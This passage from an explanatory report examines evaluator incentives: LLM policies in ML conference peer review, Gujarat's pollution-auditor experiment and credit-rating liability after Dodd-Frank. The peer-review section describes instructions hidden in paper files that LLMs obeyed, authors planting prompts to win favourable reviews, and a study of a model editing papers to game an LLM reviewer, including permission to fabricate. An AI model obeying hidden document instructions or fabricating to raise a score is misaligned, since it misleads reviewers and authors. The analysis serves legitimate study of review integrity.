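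How much a reviewer stands to lose also depends more on the strength of their own paper than on how careless they were. Suppose an accepted paper is worth 100 to its author and organisers catch a fifth of careless reviewers. A careless reviewer whose paper has an 80% chance of acceptance loses 16 on average, while one whose paper has a 10% chance loses only 2. If carelessness saves effort worth 5, the threat deters only the first reviewer. Reviewers with no paper under review have nothing to lose, so it doesn't deter them either.

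Zhong also objects that compulsory reviewing lowers quality by drafting people who lack the time or expertise. These reviewers have a reason to do just enough to protect their own papers.

### Two policies and a hidden marker

In November 2025, ICML's organisers surveyed past reviewers about the use of LLMs in reviewing and found them divided. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred permission in the survey closest to the final policies, which had only 74 respondents. The conference therefore adopted a conservative policy, which banned LLMs from reviewing, and a permissive one, which let reviewers use them to understand a paper, find related work and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

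Authors could insist that their papers be reviewed under the conservative policy, which banned LLM use. They did so for 29% of main-track papers, and then had to accept the ban in their own reviewing. Among reviewers, 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred permission and half would accept either. The organisers matched papers with compatible reviewers and gave each reviewer one policy for all their papers. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues stress that everyone under the ban had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

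To detect violations, ICML hid an instruction in the paper files that a person would not see but an LLM would read. An LLM following it would include in its review two phrases that the organisers had drawn at random from a list of 170,000. When both phrases appeared in a review, someone checked for an innocent explanation, such as a reviewer noticing the instruction and mentioning it. The approach came from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), which shows how to limit the chance of even one false accusation across a whole conference. ICML put that chance at 1 in 10,000 for the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, or about 2 in a billion per review.

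The marker exposed 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews at the conference. ICML deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers tied to 398 reciprocal reviewers. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission. Fifty-one people had used an LLM in more than half of their reviews, and ICML deleted all their reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool.

### A broken promise, not a wrong verdict

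Agarwal and colleagues say they did not judge the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. A flagged review may have been accurate, and the marker would not have caught a reviewer who wrote nonsense unaided. ICML punished reviewers for breaching procedure, much as Britain punishes testers who certify cars without seeing them.

The organisers acted because reviewers had broken a rule they had agreed to, and the organisers think peer review cannot adapt to new technology unless people can trust such agreements. Their argument is stronger because the promise also protected authors. Many authors had asked that nobody feed their unpublished work to an LLM, and a reviewer who did so wronged them even if the review was excellent.

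Kim and colleagues used a randomised experiment to partly test whether the ban made verdicts better. Among papers whose authors allowed either policy, ICML moved a random 10% (1,686 papers) to the ban. The moved papers had an average score of 3.31 and an acceptance rate of 27.0%, compared with 3.32 and 26.5% for the rest. The ban did change reviewers' behaviour. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, classed 59% of the sampled reviews of the moved papers as human-written, compared with 37% for the other papers.

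This rules out a large effect on average scores but not a modest one, because the ban changed only about a fifth of reviews. Within the margin of error, the permissive policy could have raised average scores by up to about 0.05 points, or about 0.23 points for each review that switched. Equal averages are also weak evidence of equal accuracy, since a policy could cause more errors in both directions without changing the average.

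### How many violators escaped

The organisers admit that the marker was easy to evade, and its existence was public for almost the whole review period. It mainly caught people who uploaded a paper and pasted the LLM's answer into the form. In an anonymous survey after the conference, which excluded reviewers ICML had caught, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used an LLM. If that share applied to all of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under the ban, ICML caught about one violator in six. The true figure could be quite different, because only 732 of these reviewers answered and award-winning reviewers were overrepresented.

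A one-in-six chance of losing a paper should deter anyone who values the paper at more than six times the effort saved. But that average combines very different risks. In the organisers' tests, most models obeyed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, so someone who pasted in a whole LLM-written review was likely to be caught. Someone who asked an LLM to explain a proof and then wrote the review unaided ran almost no risk. Fortunately, the riskiest behaviour also hands the most judgment to the LLM. However, a reviewer can also avoid being caught by rewording the LLM's review, which is quicker than reading the paper.

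Ordinary AI detectors would catch more people but also accuse more innocent ones. Kim and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which detectors often labeled human reviews as LLM-written when an LLM had polished them. Even a 1% error rate would mean about 500 false accusations among the reviews under ICML's ban.

Respondents who admitted to inappropriate LLM use often blamed their workload, which the threat of rejection does not reduce. Some wanted ICML to stop policing LLM use and instead hold reviewers responsible for the reviews they submit.

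### The co-authors' loss

A desk rejection also punishes co-authors who did nothing wrong. If the 497 papers were as good as the average submission, ICML would have accepted about 130 of them. In each of those cases, punishing a bad reviewer meant rejecting a good paper, and readers lost the paper too, at least until it appeared elsewhere.

One defence is that co-authors choose whom to nominate. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Which Coauthor Should I Nominate in My 99 ICLR Submissions?*, analyse this choice under a similar rule at ICLR, where a paper is rejected if its nominated reviewer behaves irresponsibly. Co-authors minimise the expected number of rejections by nominating each paper's most reliable author, but this can make many papers depend on one person. Suppose a group has ten papers and two possible reviewers, with a 2% and a 3% chance of being irresponsible. If the group nominates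 the more reliable one on all ten, it loses 0.2 papers on average and has a 2% chance of losing all ten. Splitting the papers equally raises the average loss to 0.25 papers but cuts the chance of losing all ten to 0.06%, if the two reviewers behave independently.

These calculations help authors manage their risk without necessarily improving reviews. Co-authors bear the loss but have little power to prevent it. They can warn a nominee, though confidentiality rules prevent them from reading the nominee's reviews of other people's papers.

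### Punishing bad reviews directly

ICLR tried to punish reviewers for the content of their reviews. It allowed them to use LLMs if they disclosed it, but Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Pangram classed 21% of the conference's 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. In response, ICLR announced that reviewers who posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, would face penalties, including rejection of their own papers. This is closer to accountability for outcomes, because the penalty depends on the quality of the review rather than on whether the reviewer used an LLM.

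The enforcement ICLR later described was milder. It ran two detectors on all reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely LLM-generated. Area chairs could consider this when marking reviews as low quality, and ICLR said it would remove repeat offenders from future reviewing. In its retrospective, ICLR counted 779 desk rejections for various violations, including invented references in the papers themselves, but gave no figure for papers rejected because an author had written a bad review.

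The difference is probably due to how much work each check takes. A program can search 53,000 reviews for two phrases, but a person has to read the paper to know whether a review is wrong. ICLR had 76,139 reviews to police, so it could do that for only a few.

For its next conference, ICLR will require reviewers to write an initial self-report without AI. If the final review differs greatly from the self-report, ICLR will treat this as misrepresentation and may reject the reviewer's own papers. Recording one's own view first resembles the remedy that worked for Zhou's LLM judge. But the rule could discourage reviewers from changing their minds for good reasons, unless ICLR makes clear that it will accept an explanation.

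NeurIPS bars reviewers from sharing submissions with unapproved LLMs, and in 2026 it set up an experiment with an approved one. For each paper, it randomly assigns each participating reviewer to work without help, with an LLM and little guidance, or with an LLM and structured guidance. It logs the reviewers' conversations with the LLM, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. NeurIPS has not yet published results. The experiment should show whether area chairs judge assisted reviews to be better, but it does not vary what reviewers stand to lose.

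### Rating and rewarding reviewers

Reviewers can also game area chairs' ratings of their reviews. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which evaluators preferred reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information. At ICML, reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer and received slightly higher ratings, and adjusting for length halved the difference in ratings. A conference that rewards highly rated reviewers may therefore get longer reviews, which reviewers can produce with LLMs without effort.

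ICML gave free registration to its top 25% of reviewers. Zhong proposes a finer system of points that reviewers could earn and spend across conferences. A standard review might earn 1 point, an emergency review 2, and recognition as an outstanding reviewer 3 more. Reviewers could exchange 5 points for release from an assigned review, or 100 for free registration. Conferences could also deduct points for minor offences that don't deserve a desk rejection, which would solve the problem of blunt penalties. But someone would still have to decide which reviews are good. The rewards are also small at these illustrative rates, since someone who reviewed six papers per conference and was recognised as outstanding every time would need twelve conferences to earn one free registration.

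Feedback may improve reviews even without rewards or penalties. In a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, 27% of reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews. Evaluators who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. Neither this study nor the padding experiment tested whether rewards or penalties make reviewers' verdicts more accurate.

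### Writing for an LLM reviewer

When reviewers rely on LLMs, authors can tailor their papers to get higher scores from them. Hatzel and colleagues tested this on 984 papers submitted to a reviewing system for language research, about a third of which had been rejected. An open model, Qwen-3.6-35B, reviewed each paper, revised it in response and reviewed it again, for ten rounds. Because LLM scores vary from run to run, the researchers also had the model score the unedited papers repeatedly. The table compares the last score with the first.

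| Instructions for revising | Score rose | Score fell | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 27.1% | 28.2% | −1.0 |
| Neither forbid nor encourage major changes | 30.6% | 25.3% | +5.3 |
| Do anything that helps, including fabrication | 35.6% | 28.5% | +7.1 |
| Cosmetic changes only | 36.0% | 22.4% | +13.6 |

The paper's abstract reports significant gains for up to 35% of papers, but 27% of scores rose with no revision. Cosmetic editing therefore raised the share by about nine points. Permission to fabricate evidence helped less, perhaps because the model rarely used it or its additions made the papers inconsistent.

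Cosmetic editing raised 42% of scores and lowered 19% among papers that people had rejected, compared with 33% and 24% among accepted papers. This narrows the gap in scores between good and bad papers and reduces the reward for doing better research. However, rejected papers may have had more unclear writing to fix, and no person reviewed the edited versions, so some of the gain may reflect real improvement.

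The experiment could understate the danger because an author would keep the best-scoring draft instead of the last one, though part of that draft's advantage would be luck. It could also overstate the danger because the same model edited and reviewed every paper, while real authors don't know which model a reviewer will use. Hatzel and colleagues did not test whether the gains carry over to other models, as the gains from Zhou's wrong answers did.

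Authors already have legitimate reasons to revise this way. Before its 2026 deadline, ICML gave authors AI-generated feedback on about 4,500 papers. A cruder trick is to hide an instruction in the paper that asks for a favourable review. ICML forbids this and may reject all of an offender's papers, but its own marker worked only because LLMs follow hidden instructions. Clanuwat (2026) also found in *Beyond Imitation* that automated review systems remain vulnerable to manipulation.

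LLM reviews can still be good. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found them better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. But Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews and found that LLM-assisted reviews scored weak papers more leniently. In a separate test, reviews written entirely by an LLM barely distinguished good papers from bad, while people who used LLMs as assistants did much better.

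### Who answers for a review that a model wrote

Human judgment can therefore limit the damage, and liability gives reviewers a reason to use it. How they respond depends on what triggers the penalty. Under ICML's ban, a reviewer who delegates the work to an LLM has a reason to disguise the text. If authors tailored a paper to the LLM and the LLM overrated it, the disguised review overrates it just as much.

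ICLR's rule gives reviewers a reason to check an LLM's claims and references, which should reduce invented criticism. But ICLR relies partly on authors to report bad reviews, and authors rarely complain about undeserved praise, so in practice the rule comes close to penalizing only mistaken criticism. A reviewer who wants to be safe can keep a generous LLM review and delete any criticism that might be wrong, which makes gaming easier. Area chairs could catch such reviews, but 75 of the 160 who answered ICML's survey had also used LLMs in their own work.

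A penalty for false passes would require a way to identify them. A second committee could re-examine a sample of papers, but the NeurIPS test suggests that it would overturn about half of all acceptances and only about 15% of rejections. If reviewers were penalized for every disagreement with the second committee, they would learn to reject almost everything.

Planted errors offer firmer ground truth. Clanuwat inserted contradictions into conference papers to test LLM reviewers, and a conference could do the same to a few papers with the authors' consent, then record which reviewers noticed. Only one in 79 reviews caught the flaw in the earlier experiment, so a harsh penalty would affect nearly everyone, and organisers would do better to start with feedback or rewards. Reviewers would then have a reason to use an LLM to search for errors, a task at which Clanuwat's system did well, and to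 spend less time on whether the work is new or important, because organisers can't plant a known answer to those questions.

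## Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A regulator who doubts a pollution reading can send someone else to take it again, whereas a conference can rarely establish whether a reviewer was right about a paper. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that used repeat readings to test what happens when evaluators' incentives change. The evaluators were private auditors who measured factories' smoke and waste water, the evaluated parties were the factories, and the principal was the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The experiment is unusual because the researchers measured both the auditors' honesty and the pollution itself.

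### Audits that cost less than measuring

Gujarat has about 5% of India's population and 19% of its registered manufacturing output, and the board has to monitor some 20,000 plants. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, traces the audits to a 1995 case in which a group of farmers sued the state for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, takes samples and sends a report to the plant and the board.

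Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The written rules were strict. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose his certificate, and the board could void his reports on other plants. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

In practice the board only skimmed the reports, because it didn't believe them. The plants then argued that this neglect was a reason to abolish the audits. The High Court refused in 2010 and ordered the board to ensure that the data "does not collect dust in the archives of the office", according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

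Audit prices were also too low for many auditors to have been taking all the samples. Plants under this system reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or roughly $480 at the time, and auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000.

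A plant could shop around for a favourable report, so a strict auditor risked losing work to a lenient one, much as a strict garage in New York does. Credit rating agencies face a similar conflict when they take their fees from the issuers they rate. Price competition made the conflict worse in Gujarat, because an auditor who had already agreed on the result could skip the measurements and charge less. However, Duflo and colleagues cite their own companion study, which found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in this market.

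### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 stayed in the old one.

The new system had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
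- **A flat fee.** The auditor received 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, testing for the same pollutants at the same points in the plant. Half of these visits took place within ten days of the audit. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
- **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

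To measure accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided by the standard deviation of the back-checks to make pollutants comparable. They averaged the results for water and air separately, then averaged those two figures. A perfect match would score zero, and an auditor whose water readings were 0.4 standard deviations too low and whose air readings were 0.2 too low would score −0.3.

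This scheme avoided a one-sided penalty. The colleges checked readings whether or not they were within the legal limit, and exaggerating pollution to be safe would also move an auditor's score away from zero. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so an auditor who understated one pollutant and overstated another by the same amount could look accurate. And because the fee depended on an auditor's rank, half of them would have earned the top rate even if they had all understated pollution by similar amounts.

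### What the back-checks found

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat auditors' readings at a sample of plants in the old system. These auditors did not know that anyone might repeat their readings, and the results did not affect their pay.

Audit reports and back-checks differed most on particulates, the fine dust and droplets in smoke, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, with 73% of plants in the narrow band between 75% and 100% of it. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit.

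If plants had been cleaning their smoke just enough to comply, the back-checks would also have clustered just below the limit, and they did not. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had, so the old audits hid good performance as well as bad. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one.

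The table gives the results for all eight pollutants in the analysis, recalculated from the researchers' regressions.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, from back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, from auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| False-pass rate, assuming no false alarms | 65% | 14% |

Duflo and colleagues report that 29% of readings in the old system were false passes and that the new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Both figures are shares of all readings, not false-pass rates.

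The differences in the table are false passes minus false alarms, because the regressions compare overall pass rates. Some of the improvement could therefore come from auditors in the new system starting to fail clean readings. If they wrongly failed a tenth of clean readings, their false-pass rate would have been 30% instead of 14%, still less than half the old rate. They also still understated pollution on average, by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with 0.30 in the old system, so they had not simply become harsh.

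Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors placed 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, while the back-checks found 14% in that band.

Roughly three in ten plants submitted no audit in a typical year, and those that did may not have been representative. When the researchers reweighted the data to resemble the full set of plants, the estimated reduction in false passes fell from 23 points to 19. The old-system plants that the colleges visited were not a random sample either, because the researchers gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked in the new system. The 29% may therefore not be accurate for the whole market.

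That choice did let the researchers compare firms with themselves, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once in the second year. The same firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit at plants in the new system. Honest firms displacing dishonest ones can't explain this difference, and neither can a general improvement in a firm's skill or finances, which would have affected its work in both systems.

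The same comparison is less conclusive for the gap between the auditor's reading and the back-check. The new system narrowed the gap by 0.15 standard deviations within audit firms, with a standard error of 0.10, so chance could account for the change. The estimate is less precise because there were far fewer back-checks than audit reports. But the audit firms reported more pollution at plants that were, if anything, cleaner, and the most natural explanation is that they reported more honestly.

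### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had never submitted an audit. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, but the 0.05 difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, describes the overall result in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, though the evidence for a cut in air pollutants is weak.

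Plants were hardly more likely to meet the legal limits. The share of readings within those limits rose by 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Almost all of the fall in pollution came from the highest fifth of readings.

The board's penalties may explain this. Closure warnings and orders to cut off a plant's electricity made up fewer than 10% of the board's actions after inspections that found readings up to 1.5 times the limit, compared with more than 70% after readings above ten times the limit. Better auditing raised t − f, the difference between the pass rates of clean and dirty readings, from about 35 percentage points to 86, assuming no false alarms. But V, the value of a pass, was small for a plant slightly over the limit, because failing would probably bring only a letter or a citation, so even with better auditing the plant had little reason to spend money on filters.

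A few extremely dirty plants in the old system contribute a lot to the average. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against capping because these plants had a history of violations and other samples from the same sites were also high. Their argument is reasonable, but the size of the benefit still depends on a handful of plants.

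Plants could also respond without polluting less overall. They knew the audit dates in advance, so they could run their pollution controls or turn down a boiler for the day. Unannounced back-checks could detect this, but the auditor could take the blame, because an honest reading from a staged visit looks like a false pass when the back-check reading is high. The auditor then loses money under the accuracy scheme.

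Plants could also submit no audit at all. Among plants that did submit one, the fall in pollution was smaller and not statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues think this is because especially dirty plants in the old system avoided being audited. The new system improved the auditors' verdicts but did not clearly raise the share of plants that submitted reports.

The researchers tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. They warn that the figures depend on strong assumptions and that the cost of reducing pollution includes only equipment.

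### Which part of the package worked

The experiment measured the combined effect of the four parts because there were too few plants to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues doubted that some of the parts would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with back-checks. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing them.

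Accuracy pay began only in the second year, so the researchers could check whether reporting changed when it started. At the beginning of the experiment, auditors in the new system reported 0.218 standard deviations more pollution than those in the old one. This gap shrank by 0.220 a year, then jumped by 0.257 (standard error 0.092) at the start of the second year. The estimated gap was therefore close to zero just before accuracy pay began and about 0.25 just after. Allowing for curved trends gave a similar jump of 0.284.

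This evidence is not experimental, because no group of auditors in the second year worked under the other three parts without accuracy pay. The estimate is valid only if nothing else changed at the same time for the new system alone, and at least two things did. The number of participating audit firms rose from 18 to 27, and the researchers applied the accuracy formula to the first year's readings to show auditors how it worked. Some of the jump could therefore come from the new firms or the feedback. Another limitation is that the outcome is the level of pollution auditors reported. A higher reading is not always more accurate, but it probably was in this market because auditors usually understated pollution.

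The decline within each year is harder to explain. Duflo and colleagues attribute it to plants reducing their pollution. But a fall of 0.220 a year amounts to 0.44 over two years, about twice the fall in pollution measured in the final survey, and the improvement was smaller among the plants that submitted audits. The estimates are imprecise, so their explanation could be right. Auditors may instead have become more lenient during the first year as they saw no penalty for inaccurate readings. If so, accuracy pay restored honesty that had already begun to decline, and a scheme without it would do worse over time.

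The difference in fees seems too small to explain the results by itself. The researchers estimate that travelling to a plant, collecting samples and analysing them cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than doing nothing, but the highest fee was only 17,500 rupees more than the lowest. An auditor who invented every reading and received the lowest fee would therefore have kept 8,500 rupees more per audit than one who measured everything and received the highest. Costs varied, so honesty may have been profitable for some auditors. For the rest, the penalty in the checking formula must have included something else, most likely the risk of losing a certificate or a place in the scheme.

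After the colleges had back-checked an audit firm's work near the end of the experiment, the firm also reported more accurately at plants in the old system. Those plants still chose and paid their auditors, and nobody had announced a penalty. Duflo and colleagues call the evidence tentative, but they think auditors realised that someone might now check their work there too.

The roughly 80% reduction in false passes comes from the last audit season, when all four parts were in force. The first year has no comparable figure because the colleges did not visit plants in the old system until the end. A regulator that adopts only some of the parts can't assume it will get the same reduction.

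### What Gujarat kept

Gujarat adopted only some of these changes. The board's leaders approved a reform in 2012, but a court had ordered the audits, so the board needed the High Court's permission to change them. The reform took effect in January 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random across the state, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose the assignments, and plants pay a fixed fee.

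J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* also described guidelines under which auditors would have "their work double-checked for accuracy". 3ie found that, as of 2019, the board had still not begun on-site back-checks, and its officials scrutinised the auditors' reports instead. A former official told 3ie that "only a few of the suggestions which were practicable were taken up". 3ie suggests that the reason may have been a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. The changes the board had approved did not include paying auditors for accuracy.

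The state kept the parts of the reform that stop a plant from choosing a lenient auditor but left out those that check the auditor's accuracy. An auditor on a fixed fee has less reason to please the plant, but can still save money by not taking measurements, and the plant can still offer a bribe. Reviewing reports in an office can catch missing pages and contradictions, but it is a poor substitute for a back-check because the invented readings in the old system were plausible numbers just below the limit.

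The Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), which audits India's public bodies, examined the scheme in a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat. A chapter of that report, *Other important issues*, covers audits of 26 industrial units from 2017 to 2019. The auditors' air readings did not match those from the board's inspections or from continuous monitors in the chimneys. Only six of the 26 audits estimated the total pollution emitted, and five of those estimates were miscalculated. The board had not asked the auditors to supply the missing figures, and the public could not see the audit reports.

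These findings are a bad sign, but they don't show that false passes returned to their old level. CAG does not give the size of the mismatches or say whether the auditors' readings were usually lower. Pollution also varies from day to day, which could explain some of the mismatches. CAG's sample included power stations and refineries, whereas the experiment covered small and medium-sized plants, mostly in textiles. A fair test would repeat the 2010 back-checks. J-PAL's account of the reform, updated in 2022, has no newer figures on auditors' accuracy.

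The board has also become less able to check auditors. CAG reports that permits under the main pollution laws rose from 9,251 in 2007–08 to 30,964 in 2019–20, while the samples the board took each year rose from 19,567 to 24,542. Samples per permit therefore fell from about 2.1 to 0.8. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the board's posts.

The economists' later work in Gujarat relies less on auditors. In Surat, continuous monitors send live readings from factory chimneys to the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned half of 344 factories to a market for pollution permits, and J-PAL reports that these factories cut their emissions by 20% to 30% compared with the others. Both groups had monitors, so this is evidence for the market, not for replacing auditors with machines. But a permit market needs readings that the regulator can trust. Factories could shop around for a lenient auditor,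 which they can't do with a monitor, although they may still try to tamper with it.

### From one state to national rules

Other states were slow to adopt Gujarat's reform. Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on versions of it but kept their existing rules, under which plants certify their own compliance. Neither state had private pollution auditors to reassign. India's national clean-air plan nevertheless encouraged states to copy Gujarat, and the US Environmental Protection Agency cited the experiment in its guidance to regulators.

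In August 2025 the national government created its own audit scheme. The rules from the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) call for random assignment, as in Gujarat, but they also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company, among an auditor's duties. The rules leave unclear how these two provisions fit together. If companies can choose their auditors for any audit that regulators rely on, the old conflict of interest will return.

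The national rules leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not mention the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its auditor. They forbid gifts, family ties and other financial interests, and auditors who falsify data can lose their registration. Gujarat's old system also had severe penalties, but they achieved little because nobody repeated the measurements. The national rules provide for an agency to monitor auditors' performance but do not require random back-checks or pay based on accuracy.

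When an auditor's report conflicts with a government inspector's, the inspector's normally prevails. Inspections could work as back-checks if inspectors visited a random sample of audited plants and the agency penalised auditors for large discrepancies. But Mongabay India reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant in March 2025, and the government introduced private auditors partly to make up for that shortage. The boards would also have to act on what auditors found. A former head of the board in Bihar told Mongabay India that boards often depend on other authorities to close a plant or collect compensation, which can delay or prevent enforcement.

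In March 2026 the ministry appointed the National Productivity Council, a government body, to run the scheme. In late May the council was still telling prospective auditors that application forms would be available soon.

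## Credit rating agencies made liable for errors

A credit rating is a forecast of whether a borrower will repay a debt over many years, so nobody can check it within days, as an engineer can by repeating a Gujarat auditor's reading. After the financial crisis, the US Congress still tried to hold rating agencies accountable through the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which exposed them to more lawsuits and penalties. Economists disagree about whether ratings then became better or only harsher.

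A rating agency grades bonds, which are loans that investors can trade, from AAA for the safest down to D for those in default. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. Bonds rated BBB− or above are investment grade, and lower-rated bonds are speculative grade, or junk. The agency is the evaluator, and the company or government that issues the bond is the evaluated party. The principals are investors and the regulators who write ratings into their rules. Before the reform, for example, savings institutions could not own junk bonds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation*.

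Investors used to pay for ratings. In the 1970s agencies began charging issuers instead, partly because photocopiers let investors share reports without paying, so agencies now depend on the issuers they grade. An issuer can also shop for ratings by approaching several agencies and publishing only the best result. *Did Asset Complexity Trigger Ratings Bias?* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) links this problem to complex assets, on which agencies' opinions differ more. Ratings shopping is like testing many versions of a model and submitting only the best one to a leaderboard. If three agencies make independent errors with a standard deviation of one grade, the best of their ratings is on average 0.85 grades too high, and doubling the errors doubles that excess.

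Enron and WorldCom kept high ratings until days before they filed for bankruptcy. The largest rating failure involved structured products, which are securities made by bundling loans such as mortgages. Many highly rated structured products defaulted in 2007 and 2008.

### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed

Agencies had long argued in court that ratings were opinions and therefore free speech. An investor who sued for fraud had to show that the agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy, and few cases reached trial. Under the U.S. Code, an investor's opening complaint now only has to give specific facts that strongly suggest the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the bond reasonably or to verify the facts behind its rating. More cases should therefore get far enough for investors to demand internal documents.

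This legal duty requires a rating agency to follow a proper procedure, not to be right. But investors sue only after losing money, so the duty matters mostly for ratings that were too high. An agency can protect itself by investigating more or by giving lower ratings.

The Act also lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalise agencies for misleading statements on the same terms as auditors and analysts. The SEC can suspend an agency's registration for one class of securities if it finds that the agency lacks the resources to produce ratings with integrity. In making that finding, it must consider whether the agency's ratings have been inaccurate over a sustained period. However, the U.S. Code forbids the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods used to produce them.

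*Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) tracks which provisions had taken effect by April 2014. The table shows the main ones.

| Provision | Status by April 2014 |
|---|---|
| Easier private lawsuits | In force from July 2010 |
| SEC penalties on the same terms as for auditors | In force from July 2010 |
| Suspension for one class of securities | In force from July 2010 |
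| Liability as experts for ratings in offering documents | In force from July 2010, but agencies avoided it |
| End of agencies' exemption from fair-disclosure rules | In force from October 2010 |
| Removal of ratings from federal regulations | Gradual, mostly from 2011 to 2013 |
| Detailed rules on internal controls and conflicts of interest | Proposed in May 2011, not final |
| A system for assigning agencies to structured products | Study complete, no system in place |

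The assignment system would have stopped issuers from choosing their own evaluator, as random assignment did in Gujarat.

Agencies avoided liability as experts by withholding their consent. Investors can sue an expert over a material misstatement in an offering document without showing intent to mislead, but an issuer needs the agency's consent to name it as an expert. In July 2010, four agencies withdrew their ratings from the offering documents for loan-backed securities. SEC rules required those documents to disclose ratings, so the withdrawal derailed a $1.08 billion sale by Ford's lending arm, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*. The SEC promised not to enforce the requirement for six months, and the sale went ahead. The SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010), a staff letter from that November, extended the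 promise "pending further notice". Morgan Lewis' *Dodd-Frank Act's Impact on Rating Agencies* (2010) explains that SEC guidance also let companies keep issuing ordinary bonds much as before.

The agencies escaped the strictest liability by keeping their ratings out of the documents where it applied. The easier lawsuits and the SEC's new powers remained, so Harrington, a critic of the agencies, went too far in later telling the SEC that its letter had shielded them from all accountability for many structured products.

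### Harsher ratings and weaker downgrades

Dimitrov and colleagues studied 26,625 rating announcements on US corporate bonds from January 2006 to May 2012, including new ratings, upgrades, downgrades and confirmations. They left out financial companies. About 70% of the announcements came before the Dodd-Frank Act became law on 21 July 2010.

The average rating rose from BB+ to BBB− as the economy recovered and companies' finances strengthened. But when Dimitrov and colleagues compared bonds from companies with similar debt, profits, size and share-price risk, they found that ratings had risen less than the companies' condition warranted. With those factors held constant, the odds of a junk rating were 1.19 times as high after the Act. A bond with a 50% chance of a junk rating before the Act would have a 54% chance afterwards.

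A false warning here means a junk rating on a bond that does not default within a year. With other factors held constant, the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high after the Act, which raises the probability for an average bond by about 14 percentage points. But the raw share of false warnings fell here too, from 44.8% of announcements to 39.2%.

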